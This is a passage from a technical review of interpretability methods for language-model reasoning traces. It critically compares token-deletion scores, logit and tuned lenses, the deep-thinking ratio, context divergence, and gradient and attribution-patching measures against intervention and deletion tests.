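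To check the ranking, they trained weaker models on the shortened traces. At equal lengths, models trained on greedily pruned traces did better than those trained on traces shortened by surprisal, by total attention received or by a method that learned from GPT-4's judgments of importance. This held on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and a test covering many subjects. The ranking evidently keeps text that is useful for training, and total attention received is less reliable for identifying that text.

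Singh and Hakkani-Tür then asked whether attention could predict the deletion scores. For every token, they recorded the average attention it received from later tokens in each head of each layer. They trained a small neural network on these values from 200 grade-school problems and tested it on 1,000 others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true deletion scores.

This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about the deletion scores, but those scores are an odd measure of importance. Deleting a token also removes its own surprisal from the total. Because earlier tokens can't depend on it, the effect of a deletion splits exactly into two parts:

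change in log probability = surprisal of the deleted token − increase in surprisal of everything after it

Suppose "Wait" has a surprisal of 5 bits and deleting it adds 3 bits to the surprisal of the later text. The total log probability rises by 2 bits, so the method deletes "Wait" early. It deletes a digit with a surprisal of 0.1 bits later, even if that deletion adds only 1 bit to the surprisal of the later text. The method can therefore discard an unexpected change of plan before a predictable digit, even though the change of plan affected the later text more.

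The pruned traces fit this account. Pruning removed pronouns and other referring expressions early and kept equations and mathematical symbols longest. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür scored only the probability of the answer, which removes the deleted token's surprisal from the calculation, the differences between token types shrank.

They report no baseline using position or token type for the correlation of 0.88, and both could contribute to it. A token near the end has little later text to affect, and its position also influences how much attention it receives. With values from every head, the network may also be able to recognize digits and symbols by their attention patterns. Training the same network on only position, token type and surprisal would show how much of the 0.88 requires the attention values.

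## Testing divergence between layers and between contexts

Entropy describes a single prediction, while a divergence marker compares two. Layer divergence compares predictions from two different layers. Context divergence compares the final layer's predictions under two different prompts.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

A model's final vector is the vector at layer l plus everything the later layers add to it, so its token scores are

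final scores = W × norm(hₗ + updates from all later layers)

Here norm rescales the vector, and the matrix W turns it into scores. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, simply leaves out the later updates:

logit lens scores = W × norm(hₗ)

The logit lens requires no training, but it treats the later layers' updates as zero, even though part of those updates may be the same in every context. If the later layers always add 3 to the score of "the", the logit lens underestimates the odds of "the" by a factor of about 20 at every position. A marker would then show a late revision everywhere, even where the later layers made no change specific to the context.

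*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over many positions and comparing the result with the average final prediction. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the two averages diverged by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large model from one family. Layers can also represent the same information in different ways, so W, which fits the last layer, may decode an earlier one incorrectly. In two other models, the lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the most recent input token.

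The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens scores = W × norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The vector bₗ corrects for the constant part of the later updates, and the matrix Aₗ translates between the two layers' representations. Belrose and colleagues trained both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, which greatly reduced the bias. They also checked that the lens relies on the same information as the model. At one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, they removed different components of that layer's vector and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the effect on the lens and the effect on the model's output.

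"Settled" means different things under the two lenses. A trained lens can learn to anticipate the final prediction from clues that the model has not yet turned into a prediction. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) wanted to know when the answer itself becomes readable, so they chose the logit lens. But if a prediction settles late under the logit lens, the model may have worked out the answer earlier and only converted it into output form late.

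### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen and colleagues use the logit lens to find what they call deep-thinking tokens, whose predictions settle only in the last 15% of the layers. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Read a prediction from every layer and calculate its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final prediction.
2. At each layer, take the smallest divergence found so far.
3. Set the settling depth to the first layer where this running minimum is 0.5 or less.
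4. Count the token as deep-thinking if its settling depth is at least 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up. In a 36-layer model, this means layer 31 or later.

The share of deep-thinking tokens in an answer is its deep-thinking ratio.

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If the final layer is certain of a token, the divergence falls to 0.5 bits once an intermediate layer gives that token a probability of about 0.3. The token then counts as settled, even if the intermediate layer gives the remaining 0.7 to a different token.

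Chen and colleagues describe the running minimum as a strict notion of settling, but it has no effect on the result. The running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself, and whatever happens afterward is ignored. Consider an invented token in a ten-layer model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
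| Running minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The algorithm puts the settling depth at layer 3, although the prediction moves away again and doesn't return until layer 9. If settling meant staying below the threshold, the token would count as a deep-thinking token. The marker can therefore miss the kind of late revision it is supposed to find.

A stricter definition has the opposite problem of marking too many tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* counts a token as settled only once the top prediction no longer changes. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in a Llama base model to 85% in gpt-oss-20b. A researcher who inspected every late-settling token in gpt-oss-20b would have to read most of the text.

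### Correlation with correct answers

Chen and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio in 32 settings, combining eight model configurations with four benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science questions. They sampled 25 answers to each question, sorted them into five equal groups by ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups.

The deep-thinking ratio's correlation averaged 0.687 across the 32 settings, ranging from −0.657 to 0.976, and was negative in only two. The next-best average was 0.605, for self-certainty, which averages a divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's predictions. Favoring shorter answers gave 0.594. The deep-thinking ratio had a higher correlation than each of these in 20 settings, so it was better on average but far from reliably so.

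The result also depends on the distance formula. Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives with one model on two mathematics benchmarks. Jensen-Shannon divergence gave correlations of 0.869 and 0.895, while Kullback-Leibler divergence gave −0.698 and 0.409.

Length may explain part of the relationship. In one example, a correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while a wrong answer to the same question had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The correct answer therefore contained about 710 deep-thinking tokens and the wrong one about 3,850. If each of these tokens represented useful effort, the wrong answer received over five times as much. The ratio also fell when the researchers set gpt-oss-120b to a higher reasoning level, although accuracy rose. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn against comparing ratios between models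 or settings. They compared the ratio with length but did not test whether adding the ratio to a regression that already includes length improves predictions.

### How five groups enlarge a correlation

Correlating group averages makes a weak relationship look strong, because averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose a score and correctness, both scaled to have a variance of 1, have a correlation of only 0.1 across 1,000 individual answers. The score is normally distributed, and a researcher sorts the answers by score into five groups of 200.

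The group averages keep about 90% of the variance in the score. The part of correctness that follows the score therefore has a variance of 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 between groups. The remaining variation is almost 1 for a single answer, but only about 1/200 = 0.005 for an average of 200. The correlation across groups is then roughly

√(0.009 / (0.009 + 0.005)) = 0.80

The individual score explains 1% of the variance in correctness, but the group averages suggest 64%. With only five points, the correlation also varies a good deal by chance. About nine in ten samples of this size would give a correlation between 0.6 and 0.98. Even with no relationship, about one sample in 20 would exceed 0.8.

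Chen and colleagues found positive correlations too consistently for chance to be a good explanation. But the average correlation of 0.687 is a poor measure of how well the ratio sorts individual answers. Each AIME benchmark has 30 questions and provides 750 answers per setting. If those answers were independent, a correlation of about 0.08 across individual answers would be enough to produce 0.687 across five groups.

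A separate experiment gives better evidence for individual answers. The researchers generated 48 answers to each question, kept the 24 with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, so they could stop the other answers early and save about half the computation. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning level scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% for a majority vote over all 48 answers. Selecting by self-certainty gave 87.3%, although self-certainty did slightly better than the ratio on the science questions. The researchers did not test a random 24, which would save as much computation and might lose little accuracy.

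This experiment also makes it less likely that the ratio finds important reasoning steps. On AIME 2025, measuring the ratio on the first 50 tokens worked about as well as measuring it on the whole answer, which gave 94.0%. At a ratio of 14% to 19%, those 50 tokens contain seven to ten deep-thinking tokens, and by then the model has barely begun to solve the problem. The ratio may help predict whether an answer will be correct, but neither experiment tested whether changing a deep-thinking token changes the answer.

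### Settling depth and the difficulty of a task

If late settling reflects more processing, the model's predictions should settle later on harder problems. Curth and colleagues tested this with short family stories whose difficulty they could control. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must answer that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". This takes two steps, and the longest stories in the main test took ten. Since every answer was a single token, the model had to produce it without writing out any reasoning.

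In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer regardless of the story's length. In some larger ones, it emerged several layers earlier for easy stories. Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to trace how information about a relationship reached the last token, and found that models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer. They call this limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their use of depth to the task. The evidence was clearer after they trained models on the stories.

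They also found that predictions can change unexpectedly near the last layer. In almost all the models, the total probability of the possible family relations peaked before the last layers and then dipped. One model was right on up to 50% of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers but on only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. This may be partly because the model was trained with a different prompt format. A late change in prediction can therefore be about the answer's format, even when the model has already found its content.

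### Layer dynamics and human decisions

Two studies compared what happens across a model's layers with how long people take. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied decisions in which a wrong answer is tempting. For example, when asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before Springfield.

The researchers tested 18 language models and two vision models in six domains, five of which had human data. The domains included naming capitals, classifying animals, judging logical arguments and recognizing distorted images. Their measures included the layer from which a model consistently favors the correct answer and how strongly it favors the wrong answer before that layer. When naming capitals, one medium-sized model favored a tempting but wrong city at intermediate layers and the correct one at the end.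 The smallest model favored the wrong city throughout, and the largest favored the correct one throughout.

Hu and colleagues then predicted people's accuracy, response times and, in some tasks, typing or mouse movements. Their baseline regression contained the entropy of the final prediction and several measures of the model's confidence in the correct answer. Adding a measure of change across layers often improved the regression. It still did so when they took the baseline measures from a middle layer, and results were similar with the tuned lens where it was available.

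However, many combinations of model, measure and human response showed almost no relationship, and larger models were not consistently better predictors. The researchers compared regressions using Bayes factors, a measure of relative support, rather than by how well they predicted held-out responses. The study also covered only one decision per question, so it can't show whether layer dynamics distinguish between the hundreds of tokens in a reasoning trace.

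### Resolution depth and reading times

Reading data come closer to a test of individual tokens. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) found that surprisal from intermediate layers often predicted reading times better than surprisal from the last layer. With the tuned lens, surprisal from the earliest fifth of the layers improved predictions of self-paced reading times for a collection of stories 2.7 times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. For the Maze task on the same stories, the last fifth did about four times as well as the earliest. The best layer depends on the human measure, so anyone proposing a new marker based on layers has to show that it measures more than surprisal from a well-chosen layer.

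Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, included this comparison. They followed the surprisal of the word that actually occurred, s, from the input through all L layers, and defined its resolution depth as the average position of the changes, weighted by their size:

D = Σ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, with vᵢ = (i − ½)/L

A value near 0 means that the surprisal changed mostly in the early layers, and a value near 1 that it changed mostly in the late ones. These two invented words in a four-layer model start and end with the same surprisal:

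| Word | Surprisal from input to layer 4 (bits) | Size of each change | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved early | 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 6, 1, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| Resolved late | 10, 10, 9, 8, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 6 | 0.78 |

Because every change counts, a brief early approach to the final value can't fix the score as it does for deep-thinking tokens.

Riccio and Maturo tested the measure on 81,957 words from eight English collections of eye-tracking and self-paced reading data, using ten models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their baseline included word length, frequency, final surprisal, entropy, the total amount of change across layers, and surprisal from the best single intermediate layer. Adding resolution depth for the current and previous word gave a held-out gain of 0.00026 nats per word (95% interval 0.00010 to 0.00040). People read late-resolved words, and the words after them,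 more slowly.

This is a tiny improvement, raising the predicted density at a typical reading time by less than 0.03%. It is about 2% of the gain from surprisal in the same data and 30% of the gain from entropy. It also depends heavily on which texts and models are included.

| Test, pooled over the corpora | Gain (thousandths of a nat per word) |
|---|---|
| Resolution depth, all ten models | 0.26 |
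| GPT-2 models, without the OneStop news articles | 0.02 |
| Pythia models, without the Natural Stories corpus | 0.07 |
| Resolution depth with the layers shuffled | −0.02 |
| Layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same | 0.00 |
| Depth after which surprisal stays close to its final value | −0.01 |

When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a sample of all the texts they might have used, the average gain was 0.07, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.56. This result is consistent with no effect or a harmful one. The interval extends below zero partly because useless predictors slightly lower held-out accuracy, especially in small corpora.

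Shuffling the layers before calculating resolution depth gives a fairer comparison, since the shuffled version adds the same number of predictors. The unshuffled version did better in seven of the eight corpora, by an average of 0.23 (0.03 to 0.44). This is the best evidence that the order of the layers matters.

The control with untrained networks is weaker. Tuned lenses exist only for trained models, so this comparison used the logit lens. Four untrained networks had an average gain of −0.03, compared with 0.22 for trained models. But the trained models' gain fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out the reading taken before the first layer, so the control provides little evidence about the later layers.

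The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to deep-thinking tokens because they list measures of when a prediction settles, meaning it stops changing. Neither measure predicted reading times on its own. These results don't support the idea that late settling is a general measure of difficulty, but they don't refute the marker that Chen and colleagues proposed, which uses a different definition and larger models.

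### Human difficulty and importance in a model

Even if resolution depth had predicted reading times very well, the result would have supported only a claim about processing, that many of the words people read slowly are words the model resolves late. It would not have shown whether any of those words affects the model's final answer. For example, a reader may slow down at a rare name that makes no difference to the solution of a problem.

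Even the claim about processing would need further support, because Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for their result. People may take longer on a word because it requires more computation, which late resolution also reflects. Or the path across layers may only help estimate how predictable the word was to human readers, whose expectations differ from the model's. In that case, resolution depth would improve an estimate of surprisal but would not be evidence about effort in the model. Riccio and Maturo suggest an experiment that varies the computation a prediction requires while keeping its probability fixed.

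The words that resolved late also don't look like hard steps in reasoning. Among words with similar final surprisal, they were usually shorter and more frequent. In the news articles read with the largest GPT-2, the most common late-resolving words were "and", "in", "a" and "the". In Chen and colleagues' example, however, "and" settled early. Both observations may be correct, since the definitions, models and texts differ, but they make it risky to treat settling in a late layer as a sign of thought.

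Human data are also a poor guide for choosing markers for strong models. A model that solves competition mathematics may process a text quite differently from a person reading a news story, and surprisal from larger models tends to fit human readers worse. None of these studies used resampling to test which tokens affect the model's answer.

### When token types imitate a depth effect

Averaging over tokens creates a further problem, because texts contain different types of token. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* by disturbing layers instead of reading predictions from them. They moved the vectors in the first or last third of the layers slightly towards their average, then measured how much less accurately the models predicted the token three positions ahead in grade-school mathematics solutions and in encyclopedia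 text.

The result at first suggested that early layers matter more for mathematics. The relevant score is

(early damage to mathematics − early damage to encyclopedia text) − (late damage to mathematics − late damage to encyclopedia text)

It was positive in all five models the researchers examined. They then separated the tokens by type in three of the models:

| Tokens counted | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
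|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Without whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the tokens to be predicted in the mathematics solutions and under 3% in the encyclopedia text. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at most positions in the mathematics text, whatever the correct token was, so they got many more of the spaces right. This looked like evidence about reasoning in early layers. Repeating the experiment with other models didn't expose the mistake because the mathematics text always contained more spaces.

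The same thing could happen with the deep-thinking ratio. Suppose 40% of numerals settle late but only 10% of other tokens do. An answer with numerals as a fifth of its tokens has a ratio of 16%, and one with two fifths has a ratio of 22%, even though the model processes each type the same way in both. This difference is slightly larger than the one between the correct and wrong answers in the example above. Chen and colleagues did not match answers by token type, so part of their correlation could reflect what correct answers contain. Comparing late settling within each type, or giving each answer the same mixture of types, would show how much of the correlation remains.

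### Changing the prompt

Context divergence keeps the text of a trace fixed and changes what comes before it. For a token y, the simplest version is

z = log p(y | altered prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(y | original prompt, earlier tokens)

A positive value means that the alteration made the token more probable, and the value equals the drop in the token's surprisal. Researchers can also compare the two full predicted distributions with Kullback-Leibler divergence. Both measures need only one extra pass through the model for each altered prompt.

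Some training methods rely on this score. They show the model extra information, such as the correct answer, and treat the resulting changes in probability as a sign of which tokens helped. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested that assumption on 400 traces for 100 mathematics questions. They added one of two prompts before each trace. One said a verifier had found the solution correct and praised it lavishly, and the other said the verifier had found it wrong and condemned it.

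For 82% to 85% of tokens, z barely changed under either prompt. For about 8% to 10%, it changed noticeably under both, and 91% to 96% of these tokens moved in the same direction. If z measured how much a token contributes to a correct answer, the two prompts should have pushed it in opposite directions. Apparently, z reflects how sensitive a token is to added text of this kind much more than whether the token supports a correct answer. Three other pairs of prompts, including correct and incorrect reference solutions, led to the same conclusion.

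Large changes were most common at words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while changes near zero were most common at digits and mathematical operators. He and colleagues regard the first group as wording the model could easily replace. But the formula explains part of this pattern, because a digit with a probability of 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 nats, while a connective with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.69. Context divergence may therefore partly be another measure of entropy.

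He and colleagues then trained models with less weight on the sensitive tokens, which worked better than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues had also improved on ordinary training, but they used only high-entropy tokens, which include many of the sensitive ones. Because the two methods treat these tokens in opposite ways, the success of at least one of them probably doesn't show which tokens decide the answer.

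It would be more informative to change a detail whose relevance is known. If a problem involves a tank that holds 12 liters, a researcher could change the 12 to 15 and look for tokens that become less probable, then do the same with an irrelevant detail such as the tank's color. Tokens affected only by the change in volume probably depend on the volume. Like deletion, this method would miss some tokens that depend on it, because later steps can use a copy of the number in the trace.

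## Testing gradient-based attribution

Layer markers show where a prediction changes, but not how changing an earlier token would affect the output. Gradients come closer to measuring that effect. A gradient is the slope of an output with respect to the numbers inside the network, so it predicts how a small change in those numbers would affect the output. Training software already computes gradients by working backward from the output through the layers, and one backward pass gives the slopes for every token.

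### From slopes to scores

Let F be the target, the number a researcher wants to explain, such as the log probability of an answer. Let eᵢ be the vector with which token i enters the first layer, and gᵢ the gradient of F with respect to that vector. The simplest score is the length of the gradient:

gradient size = ‖gᵢ‖

Gradient-based attribution estimates the effect of an intervention by extending the current slope in a straight line. If the gradient has size 3, shifting the token's vector by 0.01 changes F by at most about 0.03. The shifted vector need not correspond to any real word.

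gradient times input = eᵢ · gᵢ

This estimates how much F would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero. A negative value means the token works against the target.

integrated gradients = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ along the straight line from b to e)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this score in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The baseline b is an uninformative input, such as vectors of zeros. The scores of all the tokens add up exactly to F(e) − F(b).

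attribution patching = (a′ − a) · gₐ

Here a is an activation at one position and layer, a′ is its counterpart from a second run, and gₐ is the gradient of F with respect to a. The product is a linear estimate of how much F would change if activation patching replaced a with a′.

| Method | Passes needed to score every token |
|---|---|
| Gradient size, gradient times input | one forward, one backward |
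| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Attribution patching | two forward, one backward |
| Activation patching | one forward for every position and layer |

Sundararajan and colleagues give the range for integrated gradients, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gives the figure for attribution patching. For a 4,208-token trace in a 48-layer model, activation patching would take about 202,000 forward passes. Attribution patching would take three passes in total, but it also needs two runs whose positions match.

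### When the slope is flat

Sundararajan and colleagues show the main weakness of a single gradient with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient size and gradient times input are both zero, although f has risen from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 recover the full change. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1.

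Attribution patching has the same problem, and its result depends on which run is used to compute the gradient. Going from x = 2 to x = 0, it predicts a change of −2 × 0 = 0, when the real change is −1. Going from 0 to 2, it predicts 2 × 1 = 2, when the real change is 1. A researcher could therefore miss an effect or estimate it at twice its real size.

Attention can produce very small gradients in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score behind it rises by about log(1/α). If α is 0.001, the score must rise by about 6.9 to bring the weight to roughly one half. The gradient at the starting point barely reflects this possible increase in weight.

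*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slope at one point with the slope of the line joining two points. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest masked, then uses the differences between the runs in a single backward pass. In the example, the line from x = 0 to x = 2 has a slope of 0.5, which again gives the correct change of 1. This method takes far less computation than integrated gradients, but its scores depend on rules for dividing an effect among quantities that change together.

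### Choosing the target

Every gradient score explains one number, and a different number can give a different ranking. Researchers commonly use the log probability of the next token, the log probability of the final answer, or the difference between two answers. The last has a convenient property, because the denominator of the softmax cancels:

log p(A) − log p(B) = z(A) − z(B), at temperature 1

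Suppose a model working on the base-16 problem has reached the point of answering. It gives "19" a probability of 0.5, "20" a probability of 0.25 and "Wait" a probability of 0.25. Small changes to two earlier tokens have these invented effects:

| Earlier token | Score of "19" | Score of "20" | Score of "Wait" | log p(19) | log p(19) − log p(20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "answer" | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.025 | 0 |
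| "110" | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.015 | +0.040 |

When the target is the log probability of "19", "answer" ranks first because it makes the model more likely to give a number now instead of continuing to reason. But when the target is the difference between the log probabilities of "19" and "20", "110" ranks first because it favors one number over the other. The difference is therefore the better target for finding out why the model chose 19 over 20. The next token is a poor target for this purpose except at the answer itself. After "6 × 65,536 is", for example, attribution to the next token would explain only a digit of the product.

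Some researchers sum the log probabilities of all the tokens in the response. With plain gradients, uncertain tokens then tend to dominate, as they do in reinforcement learning, because the slope of log p(w) with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p(w). The ranking may therefore mostly reflect which tokens affected the wording.

### A finished trace holds later text fixed

A gradient follows information that later tokens take from earlier ones through attention, but it treats the later tokens themselves as given. It therefore misses the effect an earlier token had on what the model wrote next. Let x be the text up to some point, c a possible continuation and A the final answer. Then

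P(A | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(A | x, c), summing over every continuation c

A small change in x changes this probability in two ways:

change in P(A | x) = Σ P(c | x) × change in P(A | x, c) + Σ P(A | x, c) × change in P(c | x)

The first sum is the effect with the later text held fixed, and the second is the effect of changing how likely each continuation is. A gradient taken through one finished trace estimates the first sum from a single continuation and leaves out the second.

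The missing part can be almost the whole effect. Suppose a model writes "19 digits" 90% of the time after planning to convert 66666 to decimal, and 30% of the time after planning to convert digit by digit. In both cases it then copies the number into its answer. Switching from the first plan to the second lowers the probability of answering 19 by 0.6. But in a finished trace that already contains "19 digits", the model would copy 19 after either plan, so the gradient at the plan is close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues could identify this plan as a turning point because their rollouts let the later text change. Researchers can also estimate the second sum from gradients, but only by averaging over many continuations, which uses up most of the compute that gradients save.

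Many methods add up the direct effects of each prompt token on the output and drop any influence that passes through generated tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include that indirect influence. Suppose an answer draws 70% of its attribution from a generated "12" and 30% from the question, and the "12" comes entirely from "3 × 4" in the prompt. The direct method gives "3 × 4" no attribution, while Walker and Ewetz multiply the shares along the chain and give it 70%. In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average improvement was as high as 40%. The method still traces influence only through the text the model wrote, and it sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show which tokens counted against the answer.

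### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether gradient scores depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each pixel's scores before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training data, then compared the scores with those from normally trained networks.

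Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After the top layers were randomized, the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero for signed scores but stayed high for absolute values. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the outline of the object stays visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

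The same could happen with text. Each occurrence of a token usually enters the first layer with the same vector, so a ranking by the absolute value of gradient times input may partly reflect which tokens have long vectors.

Later work supports the result for plain gradients but gives it less weight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when only one of several objects in an image determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the weight test with newer networks, including an image model built from attention layers. Plain gradients were again among the most sensitive to randomization, but the paper adds that this sensitivity does not make them faithful to how the model works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient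 for explaining the trained model, so a score that passes may still pick the wrong tokens.

### Attribution patching against real patching

Attribution patching estimates the size of an intervention's effect, so researchers can check the estimate by carrying out the intervention. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between model components explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects.

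In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made the comparison for 14 combinations of model and task. They replaced a name or another single token in the prompt and measured the effect of patching individual components, mainly attention heads. For the five components with the largest real effects, they divided the average error by the range of real effects. They also tried a correction that adds the curvature of the target to its slope, in one step or five smaller ones.

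| Model and task | Error of attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7% | 1% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 69% | 66% | 64% |

Errors on factual recall were between 42% and 69% in all five models tested on it, and the correction usually helped little. A one-step correction also fails in the flat-slope example, because the curvature at x = 2 is also zero. Integrated gradients were about as accurate as the five-step correction in most of the smaller models, but computing them separately for each head would have taken about 25 days of processor time per task in the models with 8 billion or more parameters.

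Attribution patching ranked components more accurately than it estimated their individual effects. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and real effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the method put roughly 68% to 86% of pairs of components in the right order. It still made serious mistakes near the top of the ranking. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked only 27th, because the method underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

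Averaging over many prompts does not remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. The errors are therefore partly predictable, and learning them from a few prompts with real patching reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%.

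Estimated effects may match real effects in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.09 between the two, not significantly different from zero, in a model that controls robots. Results also depend on how the gradient is computed. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), integrated gradients and gradient times input did about equally well at finding the components responsible for matching verbs to their subjects. But on four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20 and gradient times input scored 0.14, where a higher score means that the selected components better reproduce the model's behavior.

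These comparisons mostly concern components, and none used resampling. They support using attribution patching to shortlist candidates for real patching, but they don't show how well it ranks the tokens of a reasoning trace.

### Deleting tokens

Deleting tokens is a more direct way to test how a marker ranks them. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters classify texts, and ranked the tokens by gradients and by attention. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's support for its original label remained. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the marker beat, so a useless marker should score about 50%. The table gives the win rates of gradients for five of the models.

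| Task | GPT-2 | LFM2 | Llama-3.2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 56.0 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Long film reviews | 42.6 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 91.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 29.5 | 45.3 | 83.7 | 97.2 | 53.9 |
| News topics | 48.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 55.1 |

Gradients did worse than chance in 11 of these 20 cases, and attention did better than gradients in 18. Gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", they picked out "a" and "movie", while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Gradients did very well in a few cases, but a researcher could not have predicted which ones from the model or the task alone.

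More elaborate scores do better on long responses. Liang and colleagues deleted prompt tokens in order of importance and measured how quickly an 8-billion-parameter model's support for its original reasoning and answer fell. Their method did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 question sets. On mathematics it scored 0.23 and the next-best method scored 0.35 (lower is better). The test somewhat favors their method, because the method divides up the effect of masking tokens and the test measures something close to that effect. The test also ranks prompt tokens, not trace tokens.

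### Does deletion create unnatural text?

Sundararajan and colleagues raised the standard objection to these tests in 2017. When researchers remove part of an input, the score may drop only because the network has never seen anything like what remains. A film review reduced to "gorgeous seductive" is unusual, and a reasoning trace missing four fifths of its tokens is even more unusual.

One reply is to remove the highest-ranked parts of every training example and train a new model on what is left. If the new model does much worse than one trained after random removal, the highest-ranked parts contained information that the task requires. Sara Hooker and co-authors introduced this test for images, and found that many popular methods, including plain and integrated gradients, were no better than random rankings. Retraining a large language model for every ranking would take far too much computation.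 A method called F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes the model to adapt it to altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one people use. The retrained model may also use information that the original did not.

They prefer to leave the model unchanged and compare each deletion with random deletions of the same size, which damage the text in a similar way. They ran 120 tests of reasoning steps in ten models, and an older method without random controls gave a different result in 44% of them. In 92% of these disagreements, the explanation scored well under the older method but not under theirs, because removing almost any text had lowered the model's performance.

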